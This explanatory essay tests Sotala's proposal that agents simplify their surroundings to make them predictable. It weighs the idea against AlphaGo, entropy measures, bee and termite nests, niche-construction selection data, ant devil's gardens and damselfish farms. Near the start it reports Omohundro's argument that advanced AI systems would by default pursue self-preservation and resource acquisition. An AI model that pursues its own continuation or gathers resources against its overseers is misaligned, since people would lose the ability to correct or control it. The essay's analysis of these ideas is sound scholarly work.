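# Do animals, people and institutions try to make their surroundings simpler and more uniform?

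## The claim and how it can be tested

Birds build nests, beavers dam streams, and people heat their houses, keep timetables and sign contracts. Much of this activity makes some part of the surroundings steadier or easier to predict. People usually explain each case by its particular benefit, such as food, warmth, safety, revenue or less work. A possible, more general explanation is that almost any agent, meaning anything that acts to bring about some result, has a reason to make its surroundings easier to predict, because prediction helps with nearly everything else.

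Kaj Sotala put that explanation forward in a short 2016 blog post, *Simplifying the environment*. He was writing about convergent instrumental goals, which are useful to an agent whatever else it wants. The standard examples are staying in existence and acquiring resources. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that advanced AI systems would pursue such goals by default, and he named them "basic AI drives". Sotala suggested that another such goal might be simplifying the environment so that it becomes more predictable "in a way that aligns with your goals".

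Sotala argued that an environment is harder to predict when it has more interacting parts. Go, for example, is harder than chess because a player has more moves to choose from and a single stone can alter the whole game in ways that are hard to foresee. An agent therefore needs less computation to navigate a simpler environment. Sotala allowed that simplifying might for this reason belong under two older items on the list, improving one's own thinking and acquiring resources.

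Most of his examples come from human life. Programmers write layers of code that hide details. People construct buildings with a stable indoor climate, buy insurance, and dislike both change and ambiguity. The body keeps its internal conditions steady, which he suggested leaves evolution fewer possibilities to search. He also cited an older paper by Hammond, Converse and Grass on how agents stabilise their homes and schedules. His only example of an artificial agent is DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, which he described as giving up points to make the game easier to compute. He noted an exception, which is that a player who is losing a contest may complicate the game on purpose.

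Several of these examples seem to add parts to the world. A house puts walls, pipes and a boiler where there was a field, and a layer of abstraction is more code. Sotala recognized this, writing that people often simplify by building extra structure, while destroying things can make a place harder to understand because nobody has studied what is left. So the claim has to concern the parts an agent must deal with, regardless of the total. The phrase about aligning with one's goals can also make the claim impossible to test. Whenever an agent leaves its surroundings complicated, a defender can reply that simplifying would not have served the agent's goals. Unless someone says beforehand when simplifying should serve an agent's goals, no observation could count against the claim.

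### The AlphaGo example and the efficiency objection

A reader asked in the comments whether anyone had observed AlphaGo trading points for lower variance. Sotala answered that he had seen people give this as the reason for its narrow wins, but had no source he could formally cite.

Sources for the narrow wins now exist, and they favour a different explanation. According to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), programs of this family choose inferior moves when they are ahead and often win by little. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace the habit to the training reward, which registers a win or a loss and ignores the margin. They model the chance of winning as a curve:

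σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the expected lead in points, x is any bonus, and β reflects how reliable the estimate of the lead is. If β is 1, for illustration, throwing away one point in an even game cuts the chance of winning from 50% to about 27%. With a ten-point lead, the same slip lowers it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The program then has almost no basis for telling a good move from a wasteful one, and the points it drops need not make its win any safer. Earlier in a game it may well accept less territory for a surer win, as a passage from *Nature* quoted in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust suggests. But its objective is to win, not to collect points, so it sacrifices nothing by that measure, and the example is weak support for a drive to simplify.

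The same reader's second objection matters more for the human cases. The reader argued that insurance and attachment to the status quo follow from risk aversion alone, the preference for a sure thing over a gamble with an equal or somewhat better average. Habits and conventions reduce overhead, so they belong under a general drive for efficiency, and any gain in predictability may be a side benefit. Sotala called these good points, which he could easily accept because saving computation is itself a kind of efficiency. The objection mainly casts doubt on whether his idea adds anything. If every case of simplifying also turns out to be the way to eat or keep warm with the least effort, then describing the behaviour in terms of predictability doesn't explain any more of it.

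Something can also be useful to have without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives the example of a billion dollars, which might help him reach his ends but which he is not at all likely to pursue, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, a more predictable environment might be useful but not worth the effort of making.

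Gallow also gives an argument that comes close to supporting Sotala. Suppose we know nothing about an agent's desires, so we treat the value it places on each possible outcome as an independent draw from the same bell curve. An act that is certain to lead to one outcome has the value of that outcome, which may be very high or very low, while an act that could lead to any of a hundred outcomes has an average of a hundred draws, which will usually be middling. If only two acts are available, the agent is equally likely to choose either. With three or more, the best act is more likely to be one with an extreme value, so the agent tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. This tendency can be mild. In Gallow's example, the three acts have chances of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being chosen.

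That result is real, but it supports a weaker claim than Sotala's. An agent can pick an act with a sure outcome without rearranging anything, and animals and people do not have desires drawn at random. Gallow also notes that an agent might prefer not to know what the future will bring.

### What the terms mean

Variability is how much a specified feature of the environment changes over time or from place to place. Predictability is how well an agent can tell what comes next. Tides vary a great deal but are highly predictable. Ecologists routinely distinguish the two. For example, *Seasonality and predictability shape temporal species diversity*, by Tonkin, Bogan and colleagues, separates seasonal variation from how predictable the fluctuations are across years.

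Predictability also depends on who is predicting. According to Liu et al. (2025), in *Environmental Predictability in Phylogenetic Comparative Analysis*, ecologists most often measure it by whether past observations correlate with current ones. But an animal may lack the senses or memory to use that correlation, or it may have a better cue than past observations. British great tits, for example, use spring temperature to time their breeding ahead of the peak in caterpillars (Liu et al., 2025). If the peak shifts from year to year, the birds can predict it much better than someone who relies on the calendar.

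Simplifying means reducing the number of states or interacting parts that an agent has to deal with. Homogenising means making places, things or people more alike. A town that fits the same model of lock to every front door has homogenised its doors, but it still has as many doors as before, and each lock is just as complex.

Buffering is keeping one condition within limits while outside conditions change. The set point is the value around which the agent holds that condition. Buffering often moves variation elsewhere. For example, a thermostat set to 20°C keeps the air in a house at a steady temperature without making the weather any steadier. The boiler burns much more fuel in cold weeks than in mild ones, so fuel use now varies with the weather.

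A drive is a tendency to pursue a result across many situations, even when this means giving up something else. A side effect is a result the agent produces while doing something else. Some desert snails eat lichens that grow inside rock, and the soil this produces supports a whole ecosystem. Seabird droppings turn island shrub into lush grassland. Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016), in *An introduction to niche construction theory*, use both cases to show that an animal can transform its surroundings without having evolved to do so. (Niche construction is the biologists' term for changes that organisms make to their own or others' environment.) A change may be a side effect even if it influences the animal's own evolution. Laland and colleagues report that, in theoretical models, a side effect can alter selection on other traits and then spread along with them. A steadier environment is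 therefore evidence of a drive only if there is some sign that the agent was working to make it steadier.

### Measuring uncertainty

Entropy gives the uncertainty a number. If an outcome can take several values, each with probability p, its entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the possible values. The result can be read as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which value has come up.

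Suppose a timer switches a lamp every hour, on and then off. Someone who doesn't know the time, or where the timer is in its cycle, must give each state a probability of one half. The entropy is −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1 bit. Once that person has seen the lamp's last state, they can be certain of the next, and the entropy is 0 bits. The entropy fell only because the observer learned something, and the lamp still varies exactly as much as it did before.

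*Synchronizing to Periodicity* (Feldman and Crutchfield, 2002) treats the general case, in which an observer knows a repeating pattern but must still learn where in the cycle it is. If the pattern repeats every P steps, the observer starts with log₂ P bits of uncertainty and has none once it has worked out the position. The lamp is the case where P is 2. With a lamp that is lit for one hour in four, the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and takes longer to find the position. An observer who arrives in the lit hour knows the position after one observation, while one who arrives in any other hour needs two or three. The average over the four possible starts is 2.25 observations.

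If an hourly coin toss replaces the timer, the lamp is still on half the time, but its last state carries no information about the next. The entropy stays at 1 bit however long anyone watches.

The formula also shows that a simpler signal can be harder to predict. Suppose a signal has eight settings, one of which comes up 93% of the time and the other seven 1% each. Its entropy is about 0.56 bits. A signal with two equally likely settings is simpler, but its entropy is 1 bit, so it is harder to predict. Sotala's inference from fewer parts to easier prediction will often hold, but it isn't logically guaranteed, so it has to be checked in each case.

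### Learning, leaving and altering

An agent that wants to be surprised less can learn more about its surroundings, move somewhere easier to predict, or change the surroundings themselves. If a lamp is on a timer, the agent only needs to learn the schedule. But if a coin toss decides whether the lamp is on, learning doesn't help, so the agent has to move to another room or tape down the switch.

Biologists make a similar distinction. In *How Individualized Niches Arise*, Trappes, Nematipour and colleagues (2022) describe three processes: niche conformance, in which an animal adjusts its own body or behaviour, for example by learning; niche choice, in which it selects an environment; and niche construction, in which it alters one. Laland and colleagues also count relocation as niche construction, whereas Trappes and colleagues reserve the term for changes to the environment itself. Trappes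 and colleagues acknowledge that the processes are hard to separate in practice, since a bird often has to travel to a suitable habitat and choose a tree before it can build a nest there.

Only altering the surroundings bears directly on Sotala's claim. A great tit that uses spring temperature as a cue gets better at prediction without changing the wood. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Simplifying the environment* replied with a maxim: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." By that reasoning, if agents alter their surroundings to make them easier to predict, they should do so mainly where learning fails or takes too much effort and where they cannot easily leave. An agent that works hard to make something more uniform when it could already predict it probably has another goal.

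### Four questions for every case

Whether a given case supports the claim depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Which feature became steadier, and at what scale of space and time?
2. Did anything else become more varied?
3. Did the agent give up average payoff for the steadiness?
4. Would the behaviour continue if the agent had a full forecast of the changes?

A heated house shows how these tests work. Heating makes the indoor air temperature steadier from hour to hour, but it makes fuel use more variable. The occupants pay for the fuel, but that is no evidence that they want predictability, because they would want warmth however predictable the cold was. Even people who know for certain that tonight will be −10°C turn the heating up, because knowing the temperature does not warm them. Houses are therefore good evidence for buffering but poor evidence for a drive to make the world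 easier to predict. The same test can be applied to animals without a forecast, because some natural changes, such as day and night, are almost perfectly regular. An animal that shelters from these changes is dealing with heat, cold or predators, and its behaviour has little to do with uncertainty.

A commuter's choice of train can show a different pattern. One train always takes 60 minutes. Another takes 40 or 70 minutes, equally often, so it averages 55. Someone who rides the steady train every day spends an extra five minutes per trip on average. If the railway announced each morning how long the other train would take, that person would presumably switch to it on the fast days. This commuter does seem to accept a longer average trip to avoid uncertainty.

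However, risk aversion could produce the same answers. Arriving ten minutes late may hurt the commuter more than arriving twenty minutes early helps, so they may sensibly choose the steady train to avoid being late, even if they place no value on predictability itself. To separate the two explanations, a test would have to make the arrival time irrelevant, say by giving the commuter an hour to spare at the other end, and check whether they still prefer the steady train.

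## Nests and mounds that damp changes in the weather

Honeybees warm their nests in cold weather and cool them in hot weather, which takes energy. Biologists call this counteractive niche construction. *The niche construction perspective*, an online guide to the theory, defines an organism's action as counteractive when it wholly or partly reverses a change in the organism's environment. Biologists call an action inceptive when it introduces a new change, for instance when an organism moves somewhere unfamiliar.

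Under the theory, organisms can either damp or magnify changes in their surroundings. The guide credits this point to the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, whose essays inspired the theory. Organisms even out swings in the food supply by storing food, for example, but an animal can also magnify a small difference by taking a slight change in the abundance of its foods as a cue to search for a different one. Nests are a good place to look for a drive to make the world more predictable, because some nest-builders keep the temperature very steady, though it is less clear that they do so for the sake of predictability.

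### How honeybees warm and cool the brood

Honeybees raise their young in the wax cells of a comb. Workers cap each cell with wax before the larva inside turns into a pupa, the stage most sensitive to cold. If pupae spend too long below 32°C, many emerge with malformed wings, legs or abdomens. They produce too little heat to warm themselves, so adult workers warm them.

In *Coping with the cold and fighting the heat*, Stabentheiner, Kovac and colleagues (2021) measured how well worker bees keep the temperature of their nest steady. They kept a colony of 8,000 to 9,000 bees in an insulated hive in a laboratory, with a tube that let the bees fly outside. They set the air around the hive to six temperatures, with averages from 13.9°C to 40.6°C, and at each one they briefly opened the hive to film the central comb with an infrared camera.

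The average temperature of the capped brood stayed between 34.8°C and 35.9°C, a range of about one degree, while the air outside changed by almost 27 degrees. The average on parts of the same comb without brood varied more, from 32.3°C to 35.7°C. These figures come from a single colony, but Stabentheiner and colleagues cite earlier measurements of selected brood cells that gave almost the same range. *Limits and mechanisms of honey bee colonial thermoregulation in the heat* mentions a report of one colony that kept its brood at 36°C even when the air outside was 60°C.

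A bee makes heat by tensing its flight muscles without beating its wings. *Drone and Worker Brood Microclimates Are Regulated Differentially in Honey Bees* describes how it can then press its warm thorax, the middle section of its body, against the cap of a brood cell. Bees also crowd onto the brood as the air gets colder. This insulates the comb and adds heat, because a resting bee's metabolism speeds up steeply with temperature. A bee that walks from the cool edge of the nest to its warm centre gives off more heat even if it does nothing there. Stabentheiner and colleagues estimated that resting bees produced more of the heat on the central comb than bees tensing their muscles did, simply because there were more resting bees.

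To cool the nest, worker bees fan their wings and spread water droplets on the comb, where the water evaporates. Some also expose a film of water on their tongues, which biologists call tongue-lashing. The droplets covered at most 7% of the brood nest, but they made the wax beneath them 0.6 to 4.6 degrees cooler than nearby cells. At about 40°C, many bees left the hive and hung in a cluster outside, which removed their body heat from the nest.

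These responses begin at different outside temperatures. The values for fanning and tongue-lashing come from earlier studies that Stabentheiner and colleagues drew on.

| Response | Outside temperature at which it begins or increases |
|---|---|
| More fanning | above 24–25°C |
| Water droplets on the comb | above 29–30°C |
| Tongue-lashing | above 31°C |
| Intense muscle heating | below 31–32°C |
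| Crowding onto the comb | below 34–36°C |

The temperature ranges for heating and cooling overlap, so when it is 30°C outside, some workers are fanning while others are still heating. Stabentheiner and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a central thermostat. Each bee responds to the temperature where it is, and a change in the weather reaches some bees later than others. If no bee began cooling until all the heating had stopped, the nest could overheat before the cooling took effect. The overlap uses extra energy, but a colony with large stores of honey has enough to spare.

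According to Science News' *Bad Dancers*, the biologist Jürgen Tautz and his colleagues calculated that a typical hive uses about 40% of the energy in the nectar it collects in a year to control its temperature. The temperature stays steady because the hive's energy use, the number of bees on the comb and the amount of water they fetch all change with the weather.

### Why workers that differ hold the nest steadier

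A queen honeybee mates with many males, so her workers have many fathers. Jones and colleagues found in *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004) that this mixture helps keep the brood nest at a stable temperature. *Genetische diversiteit belangrijk voor stabiele temperatuur van broednest* (Jones and Vennaas, 2005), an adaptation of the research for a Dutch beekeepers' magazine, describes the experiments in some detail.

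The first study compared four colonies whose workers all had the same father with four whose workers had many different fathers. The researchers gave each colony the same number of workers and the same amount of brood, then recorded the temperature at the center of each brood nest for four weeks. Both groups averaged 35°C, but the temperature ranged from 33.8°C to 36.2°C in the single-father colonies and only from 34.6°C to 35.4°C in the others. In a second experiment, the researchers heated the air around the hives to 40°C for an hour, and the temperature fluctuations were almost four times as large in the single-father colonies.

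The explanation is that each worker starts to fan at a threshold temperature that depends partly on who its father was. Suppose a colony has 1,000 workers free to fan and all of them start at 36°C. As the nest warms from 35.9°C to 36.1°C, all 1,000 start fanning. The nest then cools too far, they all stop, and it heats up again. If the thresholds were spread evenly between 34°C and 38°C, the same small rise would add only 50 fanners, and the response would roughly match the need.

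A third experiment tested for such differences directly. The researchers inseminated the queens of two colonies with sperm from five males each, then warmed the air around the colonies from 25°C to 40°C in one-degree steps. At every second step they collected bees that were fanning at the entrance and used DNA to identify their fathers. In one colony the daughters of two males hardly fanned at all, while those of two others fanned a great deal. The differences in the second colony were smaller. Jones and Vennaas point out that the workers that were rarely seen at the entrance may have been fanning or evaporating water deeper in the hive, so the experiment doesn't show which bees do the most cooling.

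Another weakness of the comparison is that the single-father queens had been artificially inseminated, whereas the others had mated naturally, so the groups differed in more than the number of fathers. *Modelling the role of intracolonial genetic diversity on regulation of brood temperature*, by Graham, Myerscough and Jones, avoids this problem by comparing simulated colonies with one father and with fifteen. Again, the single-father colonies held the temperature less steadily. However, a simulation can only show that varied thresholds would have this effect if bees behave as the model assumes.

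If the explanation is right, making the workers more alike would make the colony more uniform and arguably simpler, but the temperature of the nest would vary more. Sotala's proposal tends not to distinguish between making things more alike and keeping them steady.

How much the extra steadiness helps a colony is less clear. The single-father colonies stayed almost entirely within the 32–36°C that brood needs, at least in the mild weather of the first experiment, though they may do worse in a heatwave. Mating with many males has other benefits, such as avoiding inbreeding, so the steadier nest could be a side effect of a habit that evolved for a different reason.

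### Whether the brood's needs are explanation enough

The simplest explanation for all this work is that brood develops badly at the wrong temperature. If that explains all of it, we don't need to suppose that bees value predictability.

For *Behavioral performance in adult honey bees is influenced by the temperature experienced* (2003), Tautz, Maier and colleagues took pupae from the hive and raised them in incubators at a constant 32°C, 34.5°C or 36°C. Science News reports that the temperature didn't affect how many bees matured or how they looked as adults. But the bees from the coolest incubator were worse at the waggle dance, which foragers use to tell others where to find food. This result is tentative because the test used only five bees from each group. In a separate test of learning, the bees raised at 36°C did best, and the 34.5°C group did less well even though 34.5°C is close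 to the normal temperature of the nest.

The best temperature for brain development seems to be slightly different. Groh, Tautz and Rössler (2004), in *Synaptic organization in the adult honey bee brain*, raised pupae at constant temperatures between 29°C and 37°C and counted the small clusters of connections between nerve cells in the mushroom bodies, brain regions involved in learning and memory. Bees raised at the temperature that workers normally maintain had the most clusters. *Low-Temperature Stress during Capped Brood Stage Increases Pupal Mortality* cites earlier work in which bees emerged at the same rate anywhere between 31°C and 37°C, but had shorter wings and tongues, and more deformities, towards either end of that range.

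These experiments differ on the exact optimum, but they show why workers would benefit from keeping the brood close to 35°C. They kept each group at a constant temperature, so they don't show whether fluctuation around the right average would itself be harmful.

The workers' behaviour is more informative, because a need to keep brood warm and a preference for predictability would lead them to act differently. If they are protecting the brood, they should control the nest temperature less tightly when there is none, and they do. *Honeybee Colony Thermoregulation* reports that colonies without brood keep their nests cooler overall and let the temperature vary much more. Godeau (2023), in *Brood thermoregulation effectiveness is positively linked to the amount of brood*, found that colonies with more brood regulate brood temperature better, while the number of adult bees makes no such difference.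 Chemical and tactile signals from the brood also trigger the warming behaviour, according to Stabentheiner and colleagues.

Colonies still regulate temperature in winter, when there is no brood, but they do it by forming a tight cluster. The bees in the middle have to keep those on the surface from getting too cold. Here too, heat prevents a direct danger, because at about 10°C a bee's muscles start to fail and it may fall off the cluster.

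The temperature bees choose also suggests that they heat the nest for warmth rather than predictability. A nest held at a constant 20°C would be just as predictable as one held at 35°C, and would take far less energy to heat on a cool day. Yet bees keep the brood at about 35°C when it is 14°C outside. As with the heated house, even a perfect weather forecast would not let them stop heating, because the pupae need the warmth.

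By contrast, *Daily Thermal Fluctuations Experienced by Pupae via Rhythmic Nursing Behavior* examines an ant species whose nurses expose the pupae to a daily cycle of warmer and cooler temperatures. The swings increase the number of connection clusters in the adult brain, the same feature that Groh and colleagues counted in bees. The pupae benefit from this variation, which counts against the idea that insects seek a constant environment for its own sake. Insects may still prefer a predictable environment, since a regular daily cycle is predictable. Both the ants and the bees seem to provide the conditions in which their brood develops well.

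The brood's narrow temperature requirements may partly be a result of the regulation. Once workers reliably kept nests warm, pupae that could survive the cold would have had little advantage, and the species could have lost that ability over many generations. In that case the brood's needs explain why colonies regulate so precisely now, but not how the behaviour began. Early colonies may have benefited from warming their nests simply because brood grows faster when it is warm. Stabentheiner and colleagues trace the high temperature of the nest to the bees' origin in a warm climate.

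A steady temperature also makes brood develop at a steady speed. A colony might gain from having its workers emerge on a regular schedule, which would be a benefit of predictability in the strict sense. None of these experiments separates that possible gain from the benefit to the pupae, and the brood's needs are enough to explain what the workers do.

### Termite mounds

Some animals use termite mounds for warmth. Laland, in *Organism-Constructed Environments are Different*, gives the example of monitor lizards that lay their eggs inside the mounds. One of them, the heath monitor, lives in parts of southern Australia where its eggs would be too cold without the mound's insulation.

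Biologists disagree, however, about how far termites build mounds to control temperature. Judith Korb and Karl Eduard Linsenmair studied a fungus-growing species in the Ivory Coast that builds thin-walled, ridged mounds in open savanna and thick-walled domes in the cooler forest. They proposed that the termites face a trade-off, because thick walls keep heat in but make it harder for carbon dioxide to escape and oxygen to enter. On this view, forest colonies accept poorer ventilation in return for warmth.

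The physiologist J. Scott Turner, who worked on a related species in southern Africa, gives temperature a much smaller role. The nest sits low down, where the surrounding soil already evens out daily changes in temperature. Turner argues that the mound above it is mainly for gas exchange, and that wind helps mix the air inside.

In 2015, King, Ocko and Mahadevan reported direct measurements of airflow in the mounds of an Indian termite species. By day the thin outer channels heat up faster than the central chimney, so air rises in the channels and sinks in the chimney. At night the outside cools first and the flow reverses. The circulation carries carbon dioxide out of the nest.

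If the outside air stayed at the same temperature day and night, a mound of this kind would largely lose this source of ventilation. The termites use the large and very regular change in temperature to keep their nest usable, so they have no reason to remove it. The gas they need to get rid of also comes mostly from the colony and its fungus, so much of the ventilation deals with a problem that the inhabitants create themselves. It is uncertain how much of this applies to other termites, since the three groups of researchers studied different species in different climates.

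### Whether natural selection is steadier in built environments

Bees and termites are individual cases, and people chose to study them partly because their nests are remarkable. In *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection* (2020), Clark, Deffner and colleagues looked for a general pattern. They reasoned that if organisms damp changes in the conditions they live in, natural selection on traits exposed to those conditions should be weaker and should vary less from year to year and from place to place.

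The idea was contentious. Laland, a co-author of the study, quotes the biologist Douglas Futuyma's view that niche construction is not an evolutionary process "any more than a changing environment is". Other sceptics had questioned whether organisms change their environments in any systematic way, and whether anyone could test the claim.

The test relies on a measure called the selection gradient. Researchers record how many offspring each animal or plant leaves, or how long it survives, and divide by the population average to get its relative fitness, w. They then fit an equation of the form

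w = a + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

where each z is a trait, such as leg length or body mass, measured in standard deviations from its average. The gradient β is the change in relative fitness that goes with one standard deviation more of that trait when the other measured traits stay the same. If β for leg length is 0.1, then a bird whose legs are one standard deviation longer than average has about 10% higher fitness. A gradient of 0.1 in one year and −0.1 in the next would mean that selection had changed direction.

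Clark and colleagues collected selection gradients from published studies of wild populations and sorted them by the source of selection. They called a source constructed if it consisted mainly of conditions that organisms had made or chosen and kept within bounds, such as a nest or a burrow. Weather would usually count as non-constructed, and cases with clear elements of both counted as mixed. Two coders who had never published on the subject did the sorting separately, without seeing the gradients, and agreed almost completely.

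| Gradients repeated over | Non-constructed | Mixed | Constructed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 534 | 463 | 48 | 1,045 |
| Space | 102 | 84 | 71 | 257 |

These totals include borderline cases, which Clark and colleagues left out of their main results. They grouped the gradients into sets for the same trait, measured in the same way, and estimated how much β varied within a set after allowing for sampling error. If that variation has a standard deviation of σ, β will differ between two randomly chosen years by an average of 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ.

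Selection varied much less between years when its source was constructed or mixed than when it was not. The 99% credible intervals, the ranges that almost certainly contain the true values if the model is right, didn't overlap. The difference held when Clark and colleagues counted only physical structures and excluded choices of habitat or food. It also held when another species did the building, and in the studies that measured selection from both kinds of source.

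The result for space was much weaker. Selection varied somewhat less between places when its source was constructed or mixed, but the estimates were imprecise, and the difference was reversed in the studies that had measured both kinds of source. Clark and colleagues put little weight on this reversal because so few studies qualified. They also randomly cut the data on time down to the size of the data on space a thousand times, and the difference over time disappeared in 28% of the trials. A real effect could therefore go undetected in a sample that small, but an equally strong effect over space would probably have shown up, since the difference over time remained in the other 72%.

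Selection was also weaker where conditions were constructed. The difference was clearest for purely constructed sources, and mixed sources fell in between, but the estimates overlapped when Clark and colleagues combined the two. This finding isn't fully independent of the one about time, because gradients close to zero have little room to vary. Clark and colleagues found that the steadier selection came mainly from differences in its strength, and that its direction was not much more consistent.

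The study has a more basic limitation as evidence for Sotala's proposal, because it measures variation in selection but doesn't directly measure variation in the environment. If the food supply in a wood rises and falls sharply but affects long-legged and short-legged birds equally, for example, selection on leg length will be steady even though the environment isn't. A nest may well reduce variation in selection by keeping chicks at an even temperature, but a gradient alone can't show that this is why selection varies less.

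The sorting rule also makes the expected result more likely. A source counted as constructed only if organisms regulate it within bounds. If several species altered the environment in inconsistent ways, Clark and colleagues classed the source as non-constructed. They also looked for cases in which organisms had created new conditions, which the theory expects to strengthen selection in some circumstances, but found only eight gradients, too few to analyse. The comparison therefore tests whether regulation detectably affects selection. That was a fair test of the sceptics' position, since regulation might have been too weak or too patchy to do so. But it can't show that organisms generally make their environments steadier, because most cases where they do the opposite were excluded from the constructed group.

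The purely constructed group is also small, with only 48 of the gradients repeated over time, from three studies of three species. For the main comparison, Clark and colleagues combined these with the mixed cases, which made up about nine-tenths of the total. When they analysed the two groups separately, selection still varied less in each than in the non-constructed group. They had predicted that the mixed group would fall between the other two, but it didn't.

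Some cases may also be misclassified, because Clark and colleagues in most cases accepted the original researchers' view of what was causing the selection. The coders agreed closely, which shows that they applied the rule consistently, but both would repeat any mistake in the original study. Deliberately misclassifying a random 10% of the data made little difference. Systematic errors would be more serious, for instance if biologists tended to credit a nest with an influence mainly when conditions seemed stable. Clark and colleagues describe their analysis as provisional.

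They also doubt that buffering removes selection altogether. People control their environment more than any other species, yet human genes have been under strong recent selection. Clark and colleagues suggest that construction may shift selection from some traits to others. Laland and colleagues similarly argue that once an animal has built a nest, selection can favour defending and maintaining it, and other animals may evolve to move in or lay their own eggs there. A nest that protects its occupants from the weather can therefore expose them to thieves and parasites, which may arrive less predictably than cold nights do.

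## Ants, damselfish, beavers and macaques that reshape their surroundings

Bees and termites mostly regulate a physical condition, such as temperature or carbon dioxide. Other animals change which species live around them, where water stands, or how members of their group treat one another. Some of them leave a place strikingly uniform, which may be better evidence for Sotala's proposal than a warm nest is, depending on what the animal gains from the uniformity and how large an area we consider.

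### Ants that poison other plants

Some patches of forest in the western Amazon consist almost entirely of one small tree, *Duroia hirsuta*. Local legend holds that an evil spirit tends them, and people call them devil's gardens. The forest around them is extremely varied. At Yasuní in Ecuador, a single hectare holds an estimated 670 species of tree (Cárdenas, Rodríguez-Ortega and colleagues, 2024, *Long-term strict ant-plant mutualism identity characterises growth rate and leaf shearing resistance*).

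The ant *Myrmelachista schumanni* nests in the tree's hollow, swollen stems. Biologists had two explanations for the bare ground around the trees. Either the ants clear away other plants, or the tree releases chemicals that poison its neighbours. Pfannes and Baier compare these explanations in *“Devil's Gardens” in the Ecuadorian Amazon*.

In *'Devil's gardens' bedevilled by ants* (2005), Frederickson, Greene and Gordon tested the two explanations in Peru. According to Stanford University's account of the work, *Ants, not evil spirits, create devil's gardens in the Amazon rainforest* (2005), the researchers chose ten gardens, which ranged in size from one host tree to 328. In each garden they planted two saplings of Spanish cedar, a common Amazonian tree, near a host tree that ants were patrolling. They put a sticky barrier on one sapling to keep the ants off and left the other unprotected.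 They planted a similar pair about 45 metres outside each garden.

Inside the gardens, worker ants immediately attacked the unprotected cedars and injected formic acid into their leaves. The leaves began to die within a day, and the saplings lost most of them within five days. The protected cedars did well both inside and outside the gardens, so the host trees were not poisoning the ground.

In a second experiment, the researchers made imitation nest chambers from foil-wrapped test tubes and attached them to some of the cedars. They also compared host saplings with and without natural chambers. After a day, all the cedars had dying leaves and none of the host saplings did. The workers therefore use some cue other than the chambers to tell hosts from other plants.

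The ants make a patch of forest more predictable by killing other plants. The species of a tree picked at random carries up to 9.4 bits of uncertainty in a hectare with 670 species, and almost none in a devil's garden. But the ants can already tell a host from another plant when they meet it, so the killing doesn't resolve any uncertainty for them. Even if they knew exactly where each seed would sprout, they would still need to kill seedlings of other species, which compete with young host trees for the 1–2% of light that reaches the forest's lower levels.

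The ants gain nest sites, because host saplings grow up in the cleared space and the colony spreads into them. Frederickson and colleagues found that the gardens grew by 0.7% a year, or two to three plants for the largest one, which had 351. They calculated that this garden was about 807 years old, assuming it had always grown at that rate. They also estimated that a single colony tends a typical garden and may have as many as 3 million workers and 15,000 queens.

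The workers seem to follow a rule about species, since they attacked cedars even when the trees had artificial nest chambers. In that narrow sense they work towards uniformity. But *A plant needs ants like a dog needs fleas* (2009) reports swollen scars on the trunks of nearby canopy trees of species that don't normally house ants, and argues that *M. schumanni* causes these growths to make itself more housing. Since the colony will live in other trees when it can, it seems to want nest sites, and the uniform stand seems to be a consequence.

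Frederickson and Gordon reported in 2007 that leaf-eating insects do more damage to host trees in larger gardens. A pure stand concentrates the same food in one place, so a colony that makes its surroundings more uniform may also expose all its nest trees to the same enemies.

Cárdenas and colleagues found no sign of this extra leaf damage at Yasuní, in Ecuador. They compared 29 host trees that had housed only *M. schumanni* for twelve years with 29 that only *Azteca* ants had visited. *Azteca* ants protect the host from insects but don't clear the ground around it. Leaf damage was nearly the same in the two groups, at 9.0% and 8.7% of leaf area, and it was unrelated to the number of other host trees within ten metres. However, the gardens at Yasuní have at most 11 trees, while some in Peru have as many as 594, so the damage may become serious only in large gardens.

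Over the twelve years, the trunks of trees in cleared ground increased in cross-section by an average of about 44%, compared with 22% for trees with *Azteca*. Nobody assigned ants to trees at random, and growth also depended on where in the forest a tree stood, so the clearing may not account for the whole difference. Almost all the trees with a lasting population of either ant survived, so the trees can evidently live without uniform surroundings. Of 28 trees that went without ants for at least five years, only one was still alive at the end, although ants may avoid or abandon trees that are already dying.

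### Damselfish that weed their algae

Some damselfish, which are small territorial coral-reef fish, live by farming algae. Each fish drives other grazers away from a patch of algae and gets all of its food there, according to *Geographic variation in the damselfish-red alga cultivation mutualism in the Indo-West Pacific*. In Japan, *Stegastes nigricans* also pulls out unwanted algae until its patch is almost entirely one fine red seaweed, a species of *Polysiphonia*.

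Hata and Kato removed these fish from their farms in Okinawa. Other grazers soon ate the crop where they could get in. Where cages kept those grazers out, other algae overgrew the *Polysiphonia*. The fish therefore maintain the crop by guarding it against other animals and by weeding out competing algae, which would otherwise make the patch more mixed.

A later survey suggests that the fish do not generally prefer a single crop. Hata and colleagues used DNA to identify the algae in 320 territories of 18 damselfish species across the Indian Ocean and the western Pacific. A commentary on their work, *As you weed, so shall you reap*, reports that the near-pure farms were found only in Japan. Elsewhere, most *S. nigricans* territories held more than one species of *Polysiphonia*, and these made up a much smaller share of the algae. The other 17 damselfish species generally kept mixed crops and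 farmed less intensively.

All 117 of the *S. nigricans* territories contained close relatives of the Japanese crop, and these algae hardly ever grew anywhere else. The fish and the algae seem to depend on each other throughout that range, but the purity of the crop varies. If the fish weeded to make their crop uniform, it would be odd for the species to tolerate mixed crops across most of its range. Food is a better explanation for the weeding, since which algae are worth removing can depend on what else grows nearby.

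A farm probably makes a fish's food supply more dependable, because the crop stays in one place and other grazers can't finish it off. But a mixed crop would also give the fish that benefit, provided the fish could eat most of the crop. Neither the removal experiments nor the survey measured how much the food supply varied from day to day, so we can't tell from them whether the supply was more regular or just larger.

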